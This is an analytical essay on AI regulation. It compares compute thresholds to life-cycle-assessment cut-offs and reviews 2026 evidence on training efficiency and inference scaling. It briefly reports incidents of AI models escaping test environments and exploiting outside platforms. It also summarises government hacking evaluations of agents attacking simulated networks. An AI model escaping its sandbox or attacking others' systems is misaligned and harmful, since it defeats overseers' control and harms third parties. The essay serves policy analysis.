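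For a rule about misuse, the service is the harmful task an attacker wants done, rather than something a customer wants as in an LCA, and the reference flow is everything the attacker needs to do it. The average user is also a less suitable basis for comparison. An average works for diapers because total emissions equal the average per child multiplied by the number of children, but attacks depend on a few determined people, who may run a model in ways that hardly anyone else does.

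Suppose a company trains one model and sells it as two products, a chat assistant and an agent. The chat assistant has no tools and gives answers of at most 500 tokens. The agent has network access and a command line, and can use up to 50 million tokens per task. If each token takes 9.8 × 10^10 FLOP, as in DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a chat answer takes up to 5 × 10^13 FLOP and an agent task up to 5 × 10^18, a hundred thousand times as much. A rule that covers both products could plausibly use any of four units.

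Current compute thresholds use the model's weights as the unit of comparison, so a chat assistant and an agent built on the same weights fall in the same class. Regulators can compare weights before anyone has built a product, and the weights stay the same whoever runs them.

For biological misuse, treating the two products alike is roughly right. Much of the danger lies in expert knowledge and advice, and a patient user can collect through many short answers what the agent would deliver in one long report. DeepSeek's smaller model, V4-Flash, still lagged behind V4-Pro on factual knowledge when given a larger thinking budget, which suggests that running a model for longer does little to make up for knowledge missing from its weights. Comparing models also makes sense when the weights are public or stolen, since whoever has them chooses the budget and tools and can try to remove the safeguards.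 But when the concern is a break-in, comparing models hides the whole difference between the two products.

**The model at a stated inference budget.** The reference flow is the weights plus a number of tokens and attempts. A regulator could ask how many tokens a small model needs to do what a larger one does, much as the lighting analyst counts bulbs. The gain from a larger budget varies by task and must be measured. This unit fits the search for security holes in software that an attacker can download, because that work needs long effort but no access to anyone else's network.

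A limit on each answer does not limit a customer's total use, though. The chat assistant is limited to 500 tokens per answer, but a customer whose program asks 100,000 questions can get 50 million tokens, the agent's full budget for a task. A limit per customer would be harder to evade, but customers can open several accounts. Nobody can enforce a limit on a model with published weights, so a test of such a model should use the budget that a well-funded attacker could afford. That budget grows as computing gets cheaper, so an old test result may understate the risk.

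Comparisons of hacking by agents should cover the complete agent system, including its tools and permissions, because the agents act on other people's machines. A suitable functional unit might be one attempt, lasting at most a day, to take over a test network of a stated design. The reference flow would list the weights, the token budget, the software around the model, its permissions and the number of copies running. It should also include any monitoring that can stop the attempt.

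The company's two products now look very different, because the agent can attempt the break-in itself while the chat assistant can only advise a person who does. That difference lasts only as long as people have to type their questions. If the company lets other software call the assistant, a customer can build an agent that the company never tested by writing a program that passes the assistant's answers to a command line.

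Comparing systems also makes a lot of work for the regulator. Thousands of products may use the same weights, each with its own tools, and any update can change a product's test results. Testing each product separately would repeat much of the work, and a weakness they all inherit from the model could look like thousands of unrelated faults.

For harms that reach the mass market, such as bad medical advice, a regulator needs to compare products as they are used, which means knowing who uses each one, for what and how often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chat assistant answers 100 million questions a day and one answer in 100,000 harms someone, while an agent carries out 10,000 tasks a day and one task in 1,000 harms someone. A single agent task is 100 times as likely to harm someone as a single answer, but the chat assistant harms 1,000 people a day and the agent harms 10. Both rankings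 are correct, but a regulator who wants to reduce the number of people harmed should start with the chat assistant.

Looking at uses also lets a regulator compare AI with what people would otherwise do. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency counts going without a product as an alternative, and similarly, some people who ask a chat assistant about a symptom would otherwise have asked nobody. However, reliable figures on use arrive only after release. That is tolerable for frequent, small harms that a company can correct, but far too late for an attack that needs to succeed only once. A regulator who looks at hospitals and schools will also miss people who run downloaded model weights at home.

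The weights are a reasonable unit for the first selection of models, especially when the concern is biological misuse or published weights. They are a poor unit for hacking, where a regulator should compare complete systems, and a regulator can learn almost nothing from them about mass-market harm. Whether the law should use test results as its trigger is a separate choice, but any test result should be reported with its reference flow. "The model failed to break in" could describe one attempt with 500 tokens or a thousand attempts with 50 million each, which would justify very different degrees of confidence.

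## Cut-off rules, and compute thresholds as cut-off rules

Even a regulator who compares models by their weights can't examine all of them. Compute thresholds reduce the number by excluding every model trained with less than a set amount of compute, on the assumption that small models pose little risk. Life cycle assessment (LCA) analysts similarly assume, when they stop tracing a supply chain, that the rest of it contributes little. Some analysts later estimated the impacts that such studies had left out and found that they were often large.

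### Mass, energy and environmental significance

The LCA standard ISO 14044 gives three cut-off criteria. Under the mass criterion, the analyst includes inputs until they make up a chosen share of the product system's total input mass, say 99 per cent. The energy criterion works the same way with energy. Under the environmental significance criterion, the analyst also includes any input that adds more than a set amount to a burden of special concern, however little the input weighs.

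Mass is the easiest cut-off criterion to apply, because manufacturers know what their parts weigh. But a 200-gram fluorescent lamp may contain about 4 milligrams of mercury, or 0.002 per cent of its weight. An analyst who stops at 99 per cent of the mass can leave out the mercury, which is the main reason the lamp shouldn't go in an ordinary bin. ISO 14044 therefore warns against using mass alone.

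Environmental significance would catch the mercury, because mercury is well known to be toxic. It works less well for an obscure supplier four steps up the chain. To show that the supplier's contribution is negligible, the analyst has to estimate it, which is the work the cut-off was supposed to save. Suh, Lenzen and colleagues (2004), in *System boundary selection for life cycle inventories using hybrid approaches*, point out that practitioners have often never assessed the processes they exclude, so they can't guarantee that those processes are negligible, and their cut-off decisions typically have no scientific basis.

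### What a cut-off loses

The loss has a simple definition:

truncation error = 1 − (counted burden ÷ total burden)

The hard part is the total. Analysts estimate it from input-output tables, in which national statisticians record how much each industry buys from every other. If *y* is the list of goods someone buys and *A* the table of purchases that each industry makes per dollar of its output, the production needed across the whole economy is

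y + Ay + A²y + A³y + … = (I − A)⁻¹y

where *I* is the identity matrix. The first term is the final producers' own output, the next is their suppliers' output, then comes that of the suppliers' suppliers, and so on without end. Multiplying each industry's output by its energy use per dollar gives the total energy. An analyst who traces the chain by hand, known as process analysis, has to stop after a few terms.

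In a toy economy with a single industry that buys *a* dollars of inputs for every dollar of output, an analyst who stops after *n* rounds of suppliers misses a share of the total equal to a^(n+1).

| Inputs per dollar of output | Producer only | One round of suppliers | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |
| $0.70 | 70% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

Lenzen (2000), in *Errors in Conventional and Input-Output-based Life-Cycle Inventories*, compared process analyses covering up to three rounds of suppliers with input-output totals for real products. The truncation error varied with the product and could be around 50 per cent. Input-output tables are also crude, since they treat everything an industry makes as one average product, so Lenzen ran Monte Carlo simulations, which recalculate the totals many times with random errors in the data. The errors in the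 input-output results were often smaller than the truncation errors of even a three-round process analysis. Suh and colleagues likewise report that excluded processes can contribute as much as the included ones.

Later work made the 50 per cent figure less certain. In *Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input-Output Analysis*, Ward, Wenz and colleagues (2018) applied different estimation methods and cut-offs to the same input-output data and got significantly different errors. They also note that most estimates measure the error against a "complete" total that the researchers constructed themselves. Stricter cut-offs did little to reduce the error, likely in part because databases of industrial processes leave out whole kinds of activity, such as services, which an analyst can't recover by including ever smaller quantities of steel and plastic.

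The usual remedy is a hybrid analysis, which uses detailed process data where they exist and fills the gaps from input-output tables. *Methods in Life Cycle Inventory (LCI) of a product* (Suh and Huppes, 2005) distinguishes three forms. A tiered analysis adds input-output estimates for whatever the process data miss. An input-output-based analysis starts from the economy-wide table and splits its broad industries into finer ones. An integrated analysis combines both kinds of data in one set of equations.

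Suppose, with invented numbers, that the maker of a hand dryer spends $300 on inputs for each one. Process data cover $200 of that and give 40 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The other $100 goes on design, insurance and small parts, and the tables give an average of 0.3 kilograms per dollar for such purchases:

hybrid total = 40 + (100 × 0.3) = 70 kg

truncation error without the tables = 1 − 40/70 = 43%

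The extra 30 kilograms is a rough estimate, but leaving those purchases out treats them as zero. In *Input/Output analysis*, a chapter hosted by Denmark's environment agency, Lenzen calls input-output analysis the only way to avoid such large errors, though the journal article more cautiously describes it as one way.

### Equal and unequal omissions

A large truncation error doesn't always change a study's conclusion. Suppose product A has a true burden of 100 and product B a true burden of 120.

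| | True burden | Half omitted from both | 20% omitted from A, 50% from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| Product B | 120 | 60 | 60 |

If the analyst omits half of each product's total, B still comes out 20 per cent worse, but the ranking reverses when the omitted shares differ enough.

A threshold compares each product with a fixed number, so it can give the wrong result even when the same share of each product's burden is left out. If legislators want to catch anything above 110, the threshold should catch only B, but with half of each burden missing it catches neither product. Halving the limit to 55 corrects this, but no limit works when the omissions are unequal, because any limit low enough to catch B at 60 also catches A at 80.

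### The argument for a compute threshold

A compute threshold is a cut-off by mass, because it uses a quantity that is easy to count but doesn't measure danger. President Biden's revoked order also set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which is close to a criterion of environmental significance. The European Commission's power to designate individual smaller models serves a similar purpose.

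Leaving out the models below a threshold makes sense if three things are true:

1. Training compute tracks capability.
2. Capability tracks risk.
3. Whatever the count leaves out is small, or roughly proportionate to what it includes.

Heim and Koessler defended this kind of rule at length in 2024. They base the link between compute and capability on scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's training compute and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to do better at other tasks. However, they describe the relationship as holding "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", and a legal threshold applies to models from different years and companies, which may differ in both.

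Capability raises risk in two ways. Many abilities, such as finding security holes, serve attackers as well as defenders. People also use a capable model more widely and rely on it more, so its failures do more damage. Heim and Koessler accept that some high-compute models pose little danger and some low-compute models pose a lot. They expect other laws to deal with part of the risk from low-compute models.

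The assumption about omissions is the weakest. Heim and Koessler would count only the large pre-training run, because researchers had fitted the scaling laws to pre-training compute, fine-tuning added only a few per cent to the total, and downstream developers fine-tune models so often that counting it would be impractical. Yet they also cite estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If an enhancement that uses 1 per cent of the operations has an effect of that size, it is like the mercury in the lamp, a small input with a large effect.

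If every developer gained tenfold from such enhancements, legislators could account for them by setting the threshold ten times lower. But suppose two companies each spend 10^25 FLOP on pre-training, and one gains a factor of 5 while the other gains 20. Their models then perform like models with 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, which fall on opposite sides of the American threshold. American and European rules have since included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. This is an improvement now that developers spend much more on reinforcement learning, but the total still counts operations rather than how much they improve the model.

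Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds largely on practical grounds. A developer can easily estimate training compute before training begins, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it without learning trade secrets. A developer who cuts compute to escape the rule will generally end up with a worse model. Risk estimates and capability tests are better guides to danger, but they are harder to carry out and come too late to serve as a first filter. If a regulator requires precautions at the threshold, Heim and Koessler would let the developer drop them once tests show they are unnecessary.

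Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that training compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had identified some real challenges but had misjudged what thresholds can do and how existing rules use them. They expected better algorithms to gradually weaken the link between a given threshold and level of risk.

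If the threshold serves as a first filter, later tests can clear a harmless model it catches, but nobody runs those tests on a dangerous model it misses. This is a reason to set the threshold low, as long as crossing it brings only light duties.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Two years later, Hooker's warning about obsolescence looks well founded. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Some of the models below 10^26 FLOP had advanced the frontier. The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, which mainly discusses whether companies should pace AI development by pre-training loss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same point about compute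 in a post on X and explained what it meant for regulation.

Both attribute the low totals to better algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP on any one training run, even with no limit on the speed of its internal research. Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research.

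According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified on X that the totals include post-training and reinforcement learning. That rules out the easiest explanation, that Anthropic had counted only pre-training and done most of the training afterwards.

Anthropic didn't say which models fell below 10^26 or give a total for any of them. It is also unclear from reports of the disclosure whether the totals include the compute used to generate synthetic data or to train larger models from which a smaller Claude model may have learned, so outsiders can't compare them with the totals required under European or Californian law. A company could keep each run below 10^26 while using far more compute than that on the experiments and data that made the run efficient.

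In a comment under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Nesov thinks Anthropic's strongest released models, Fable and Mythos, may have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, probably along with Opus 5.5, and that several earlier Opus models took less. These are guesses, and training compute is hard for outsiders to estimate. Nesov had earlier put the initial training of the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 operations and has now revised the estimate downwards. One source of uncertainty is whether the chips calculated with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, because they can do more 8-bit operations per second. The American statutes count either kind as one operation.

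If Nesov is right, a threshold of 10^26 still covers the strongest models. It doesn't cover others that Anthropic places at the frontier, so SB 53 doesn't require a report if one of them causes an incident. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese news report, McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had already left an incident connected with Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation.

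The disclosure is less of a problem for EU law, because the EU threshold is ten times lower. A Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would fall below the threshold in the three American state laws but above the EU's. The EU threshold would have missed a frontier model only if that model took less than 10^25 operations, and "considerably less" is too vague to establish whether any did.

McCandlish also says that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. If so, leaving efficiency out of the count affects companies unequally and can reverse the ranking of their models. Suppose one company uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP with methods five times as efficient as its rival's, and the rival uses 1.2 × 10^26. The efficient company's model performs like one the rival trained with 3 × 10^26, yet the 10^26 threshold covers only the rival's weaker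 model. Researchers call compute adjusted for efficiency "effective compute". Heim and Koessler rate it a better proxy for risk than the plain count but much harder to measure, since it requires comparing methods that companies keep secret.

### The dispute over 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the compute threshold of 10^26 a starting point, and since June 2026 it has proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects the change to bring more Claude models under regulation and perhaps to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and considers this reasonable.

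David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised the proposal on 30 November. He argued that it would apply rules for the most advanced AI to smaller firms and independent developers with less capable systems, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Rich companies could absorb the costs more easily, so the rules would favour them over their challengers. The article puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

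The 10^27 FLOP figure was reasonable on older evidence. In 2024 Heim and Koessler reported that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer that used 10^25 FLOP in mid-2023 would have reached about 10^27 by the end of 2026. Four days after Sacks spoke, Anthropic disclosed that several of its frontier models hadn't followed the trend. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is within a factor of ten of the compute used for a model that took less than 10^26, so it can't be dismissed as a rule about much weaker systems.

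Sacks's point about small firms doesn't depend on that comparison. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, Nvidia's A100 processor would need about 22 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. Assuming an hour costs a dollar, the run would cost $22 million. A well-funded start-up can pay that, though a hobbyist can't, and newer chips make the same run cheaper. The threshold would also be close to the compute used for some strong open-weight competitors, since pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took just under 10^25 operations.

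A small firm's costs depend on the duties attached to the compute threshold. SB 53's heavier duties apply only above its revenue limit of $500 million, which legislators raised from $100 million. Anthropic's proposal also concerns large developers, and if "large" means the same thing there, a start-up with revenue of $20 million would have no new duties. If legislators lowered the compute threshold for everyone, the start-up would have only the lighter reporting duties, which would cost real money but little compared with a $22 million training run. The objection is strongest against a law that ties expensive duties, such as independent audits, to compute alone.

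A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists several changes meant to address opponents' concerns, including the higher revenue limit and the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold. California's cut-off is thus partly a political compromise, and the reason given for it is not an estimate that the excluded models pose negligible risk. Suh and colleagues made much the same complaint about cut-offs in LCA.

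A lower threshold would bring in more models, but it has the same limitation that Ward and colleagues found with stricter cut-offs in LCA: it can't recover what the count never included, such as how long people run a model or which tools they connect to it. California may widen the system boundary. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to meet, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) links these recommendations to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

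### How a fixed threshold ages

If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls:

compute needed after t years = original compute ÷ g^t

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Nesov guesses about threefold for the pre-training methods that became available in 2026.

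| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough | Compute needed after three years to match an original 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 15 months | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP therefore offsets between 15 and 25 months of progress. The 10^26 figure dates from October 2023, so at either rate, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 would be more capable than one trained with 10^26 FLOP back then.

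These calculations probably exaggerate what someone can do with a small training run, because many improvements help large runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures. A mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of a model's parameters for each token, might save a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 at 10^20. A rate measured near the frontier may therefore not apply to a run of 10^23 FLOP. It also doesn't apply to a developer who doesn't know the new methods, which companies have commercial reasons to keep secret.

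People who want international limits on AI have a similar problem. backslashN worries about a proposal, Plan A, that would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier training fits into smaller clusters, more clusters could escape notice. Nesov replies that the risk depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the new methods save a factor of three, a rival using those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. Another year of progress at the same rate would reduce that to about 3 × 10^25.

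Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise a threshold, for instance if experience shows that models at a given level are harmless, or if cheaper computing brings in too many small firms. Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on the danger it targets. The knowledge someone needs to make a pathogen stays roughly the same from year to year, so a threshold meant to catch models that can supply it has to fall as training methods become more efficient. A threshold meant to pick out the few most advanced models should follow the compute those models use. That compute grew for years, but Kaplan thinks it may now stay below 10^26 operations per run.

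None of the American state laws schedules a reduction in its compute threshold. New York's new office will first report on possible changes in 2028, more than four years after the 10^26 FLOP threshold entered American policy. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, by then a developer will need about 10^24 FLOP to match what 10^26 could do in 2023.

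## How much capability inference compute adds

A model can do more than its training compute suggests if it is trained with better methods or uses more compute each time someone runs it. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's charts showed its score on a hard mathematics test rising both with further reinforcement learning and with the inference compute used on each question. Current thresholds don't count the compute a released model uses to answer users' questions, so extra inference compute can make a model more capable without bringing it closer to a threshold.

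### Longer reasoning, more attempts and search

A model can reason for longer within a single attempt. Because each new token depends on the earlier ones, writing out the steps lets the model split a problem into parts, notice an error and try another approach. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling. In parallel scaling, the model makes many separate attempts at the same problem, and a person or program picks one. Search methods combine the two by extending several partial solutions, scoring them and continuing with the most promising.

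For separate attempts the arithmetic is simple. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99 per cent chance in 500. If the model cannot solve the problem because it lacks a fact it needs, extra attempts do not help.

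Whoever runs the model also has to recognise the right attempt. Some tasks come with a checker, such as the tests for a program, or a login attempt that shows an attacker at once whether it worked. Without a checker, the usual substitute is to choose the answer that appears most often, which works if that answer is right. If the right answer turns up in 1 per cent of attempts and a particular wrong answer in 5 per cent, making more attempts increases the chance that the wrong answer beats the right one.

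Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much models benefit from being told whether their answers are right. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), six models from Anthropic and OpenAI could answer the same question repeatedly. In half the runs, the model was told after each submission whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, resubmitting raised the share of questions solved by 25 percentage points with this feedback and by 9 points without it. Feedback also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, but made no significant difference on the other three tests.

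One of those three was HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against physicians' criteria. Splitting a fixed budget into ten attempts and counting only the best raised the success rate from 50 to 78 per cent. The higher figure assumes that someone can identify the best attempt. Without that help, models on this test reached a good answer and then moved on to a worse one.

Better training reduces the amount of search a system needs. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined over a hundred million positions a second, using hand-written rules to discard bad lines. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used one trained network to propose moves and another to judge positions, and it examined orders of magnitude fewer positions even though Go is more complex than chess.

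### Ord's argument

Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, argued in 2025 that inference scaling could undermine rules based on training compute. The consequences depend on where companies spend the extra inference. If they spend it at deployment, on users' tasks, the argument has four premises:

1. Extra inference on a task can replace training compute.
2. It can do so over several orders of magnitude before performance levels off.
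3. Some users have few enough tasks to afford it.
4. Regulators select models by training compute alone.

A model below a threshold could then perform like one above it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. The rule equates this to training with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP, or about 6 × 10^26, which Ord rounds up to 10^27. A model trained with a tenth of the compute that triggers the European presumption would therefore perform like one well above the American thresholds.

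A user who spends a hundred times as much inference compute on each task can run only a hundredth as many tasks on the same chips. This makes stolen or downloaded weights less attractive to a company that wants to serve millions of people, but it hardly matters to someone who wants help with a few steps towards a chemical or biological weapon. Ord expects more models to become good enough for such a person.

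Companies can instead use inference compute during training, to generate better data for the next model. Capability might climb quickly if extra inference improves a model's answers, and if developers can train a new model to give those answers directly and repeat the process many times. Outsiders might then learn of the gains only when the company releases something.

Ord's claim about compute thresholds softened during 2025, from "breaking" the strategy in February to complicating it by October, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). Ord added that regulators need not abandon thresholds, because heavily trained models also gain from inference and will probably remain the most capable. Ord also raised the possibility of a lower threshold for models trained to use a lot of inference.

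### What an order of magnitude costs

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated exchange rates between training and inference compute in 2023, one technique at a time. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, reproduces their table. For each technique, the table gives the widest ranges of training and inference compute over which the trade works, in orders of magnitude. The last column here divides one range by the other.

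| Technique | Range in training | Range in inference | Inference per order of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many attempts, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Many attempts, costly checking | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Tree search, as in Go programs | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Pruning (removing less useful parameters) | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 |
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

"Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference" found that 1 to 2 orders of magnitude more inference compute generally saves about 1 order of magnitude of training compute. In the paper's table, tasks whose answers take little compute to check require the most extra inference for each order of magnitude of training saved. However, they can save three times as many orders of magnitude in total as tasks whose answers take a lot of compute to check. The table has no figure for chains of reasoning, the technique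 that o1 made prominent a year later.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that increasing inference compute by 2 to 3 orders of magnitude can generally replace about 2 orders of magnitude of training compute, after which performance usually levels off. For mathematics and code, they estimate that 5 to 6 orders of magnitude of inference compute can replace 3 to 4 of training compute. In one coding test they cite, a thousandfold increase in inference compute was equivalent to more than a hundredfold increase in training compute.

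One proposal is for regulators to convert unusually heavy inference into training compute and add it to the model's total. Its example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP whose developer raises inference from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP per request. The proposal gives this as an increase of 3 orders of magnitude, but it is 4. The starting point is also very low. At 2 operations per parameter, 10^11 FLOP is enough for a single token from a model with 50 billion parameters, and 10^15 is enough for ten thousand tokens, a normal answer length for a reasoning model. Under this method, many ordinary products would have their training totals multiplied by a hundred.

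The newest estimate comes from Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (August 2026), which grouped public benchmark results by the models' estimated training compute and the tokens they used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. Models with more training compute scored higher at any number of tokens. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70 per cent, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300.

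Ruiloba Portilla reports this as 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute for 1 order of magnitude of training compute. But 1.6 million tokens is about 14 times 111,300, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. The token counts also seem to be totals for a whole run of the benchmark, which has 198 questions. That would be roughly 8,000 and 560 tokens per question, with the same ratio.

A smaller model uses less compute per token, so its inference compute rises by less than its token count. Under the standard recipe for getting the most from a given amount of training compute, ten times the compute goes into a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on 3.2 times as much data. The smaller model could then generate 14 times as many tokens with only about 4.5 times as much compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Actual models can be closer in size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times the training compute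 of gpt-oss-20b but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters, and a gap like that would raise the figure to about 1 order. On this evidence, making up for a tenfold reduction in training compute takes somewhere between 0.7 and 1.2 orders of magnitude more inference compute. The estimate is rough, because developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute and few public results exist for any one combination of training and tokens.

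In Ord's example, inference compute replaces the 3 orders of magnitude of training compute between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. If replacing each order of training takes 1.2 orders of inference, this would take about 3.5 orders of inference, close to the 4 that Ord assumed. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the data weaken Ord's case, but the two nearly agree on how much inference is needed to replace each order of training and differ mainly on how far this substitution can continue. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* puts the limit at "often a few orders of magnitude", which could be enough for Ord's example or fall well short of it.

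### Where performance levels off

Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns among the models released in every half-year studied. Scores leveled off or fell past a certain number of tokens, although that number has generally grown over time.

This is weaker evidence for a ceiling than it looks. Most of the data points come from different models, and no single model was tested at increasing budgets, so some of the longest runs may come from mediocre models that produce needlessly long answers. The benchmarks also lean towards science and mathematics, and the analysis leaves out repeated attempts, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges.

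McFadyen and colleagues raised the budgets directly. They ran each model five times on every task, with limits of 5 to 100 million tokens per run, and summarised the older text whenever a run outgrew the model's working memory. They counted a model as still improving if its score at the token limit was rising by at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. For the two hacking tests, they reused AISI's earlier data, in which the models learned whether they had succeeded.

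| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit tried (tokens) | Gain beyond usual limit | Models still improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | Not compared | 50 million | Not compared | All ten |
| The Last Ones, an attack on a simulated network | Not compared | 100 million | Not compared | Three of five |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six |
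| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Some |
| FrontierMath, expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Some |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems, and the gains there and on Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the usual token limits on those tests are already generous. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on those tests by about 25 per cent. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model had levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

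AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports hacking tests run with the security company Irregular in March 2026. Success rates showed no general plateau within the token budgets tested, and each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. Returns per token still diminished, because each doubling took twice as many extra tokens as the one before. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

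Runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. If cost rises in proportion to tokens, doubling the limit five more times would raise the average to $320, which is still little for a serious break-in. Running a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro for 50 million tokens takes about one two-millionth of its pre-training compute.

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI roughly estimates that a task needs thousands of tokens if it takes a skilled person a minute, millions if it takes an hour and billions if it takes a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

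AISI also estimates the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI had earlier found that the length doubled every 4.7 months in tests at the lower limit. A sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, so on that trend, raising the token limit twentyfold had the same effect as about 13 months of progress in models.

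These findings may not apply to everything agents do. AISI notes that results from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, suggest the gains don't continue on all software tasks. The gains also vary within computer security. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared Cybench, a set of hacking problems, with BOTS v1, in which agents investigate security incidents. Success on Cybench rose with money and tokens. On BOTS v1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score at a lower cost than some rivals, and further spending often went to more database searches after the agent had already missed the decisive clue. One possible explanation is that a hacker usually knows when an attack has worked, while an investigator may not know that something is missing. If so, cheap inference helps attackers more than the people who investigate them, but a single pair of tests is weak evidence for this.

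### Better models make better use of it

More inference compute does not simply substitute for a more capable model. On The Last Ones, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early, apparently because it wasn't capable enough to use the extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. Reductions in token use were less regular.

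Ruiloba Portilla compared the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released on the same day, so a difference in age can't explain the results. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, but the larger model generally gained more on harder tests. The exact ratios mean little because the comparison uses only two reasoning settings per model, but the pattern suggests that extra inference compute is a poor substitute for training on the tasks that worry regulators most.

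That is reassuring for a compute threshold only if good models need a lot of training compute. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests that good models now need less than they used to. A developer with efficient methods could stay under 10^26 FLOP and still have a model that uses 50 million tokens very well. AISI's studies can't show how much training the tokens replace, because they compare models by release date, and most of those models' developers haven't published their training compute.

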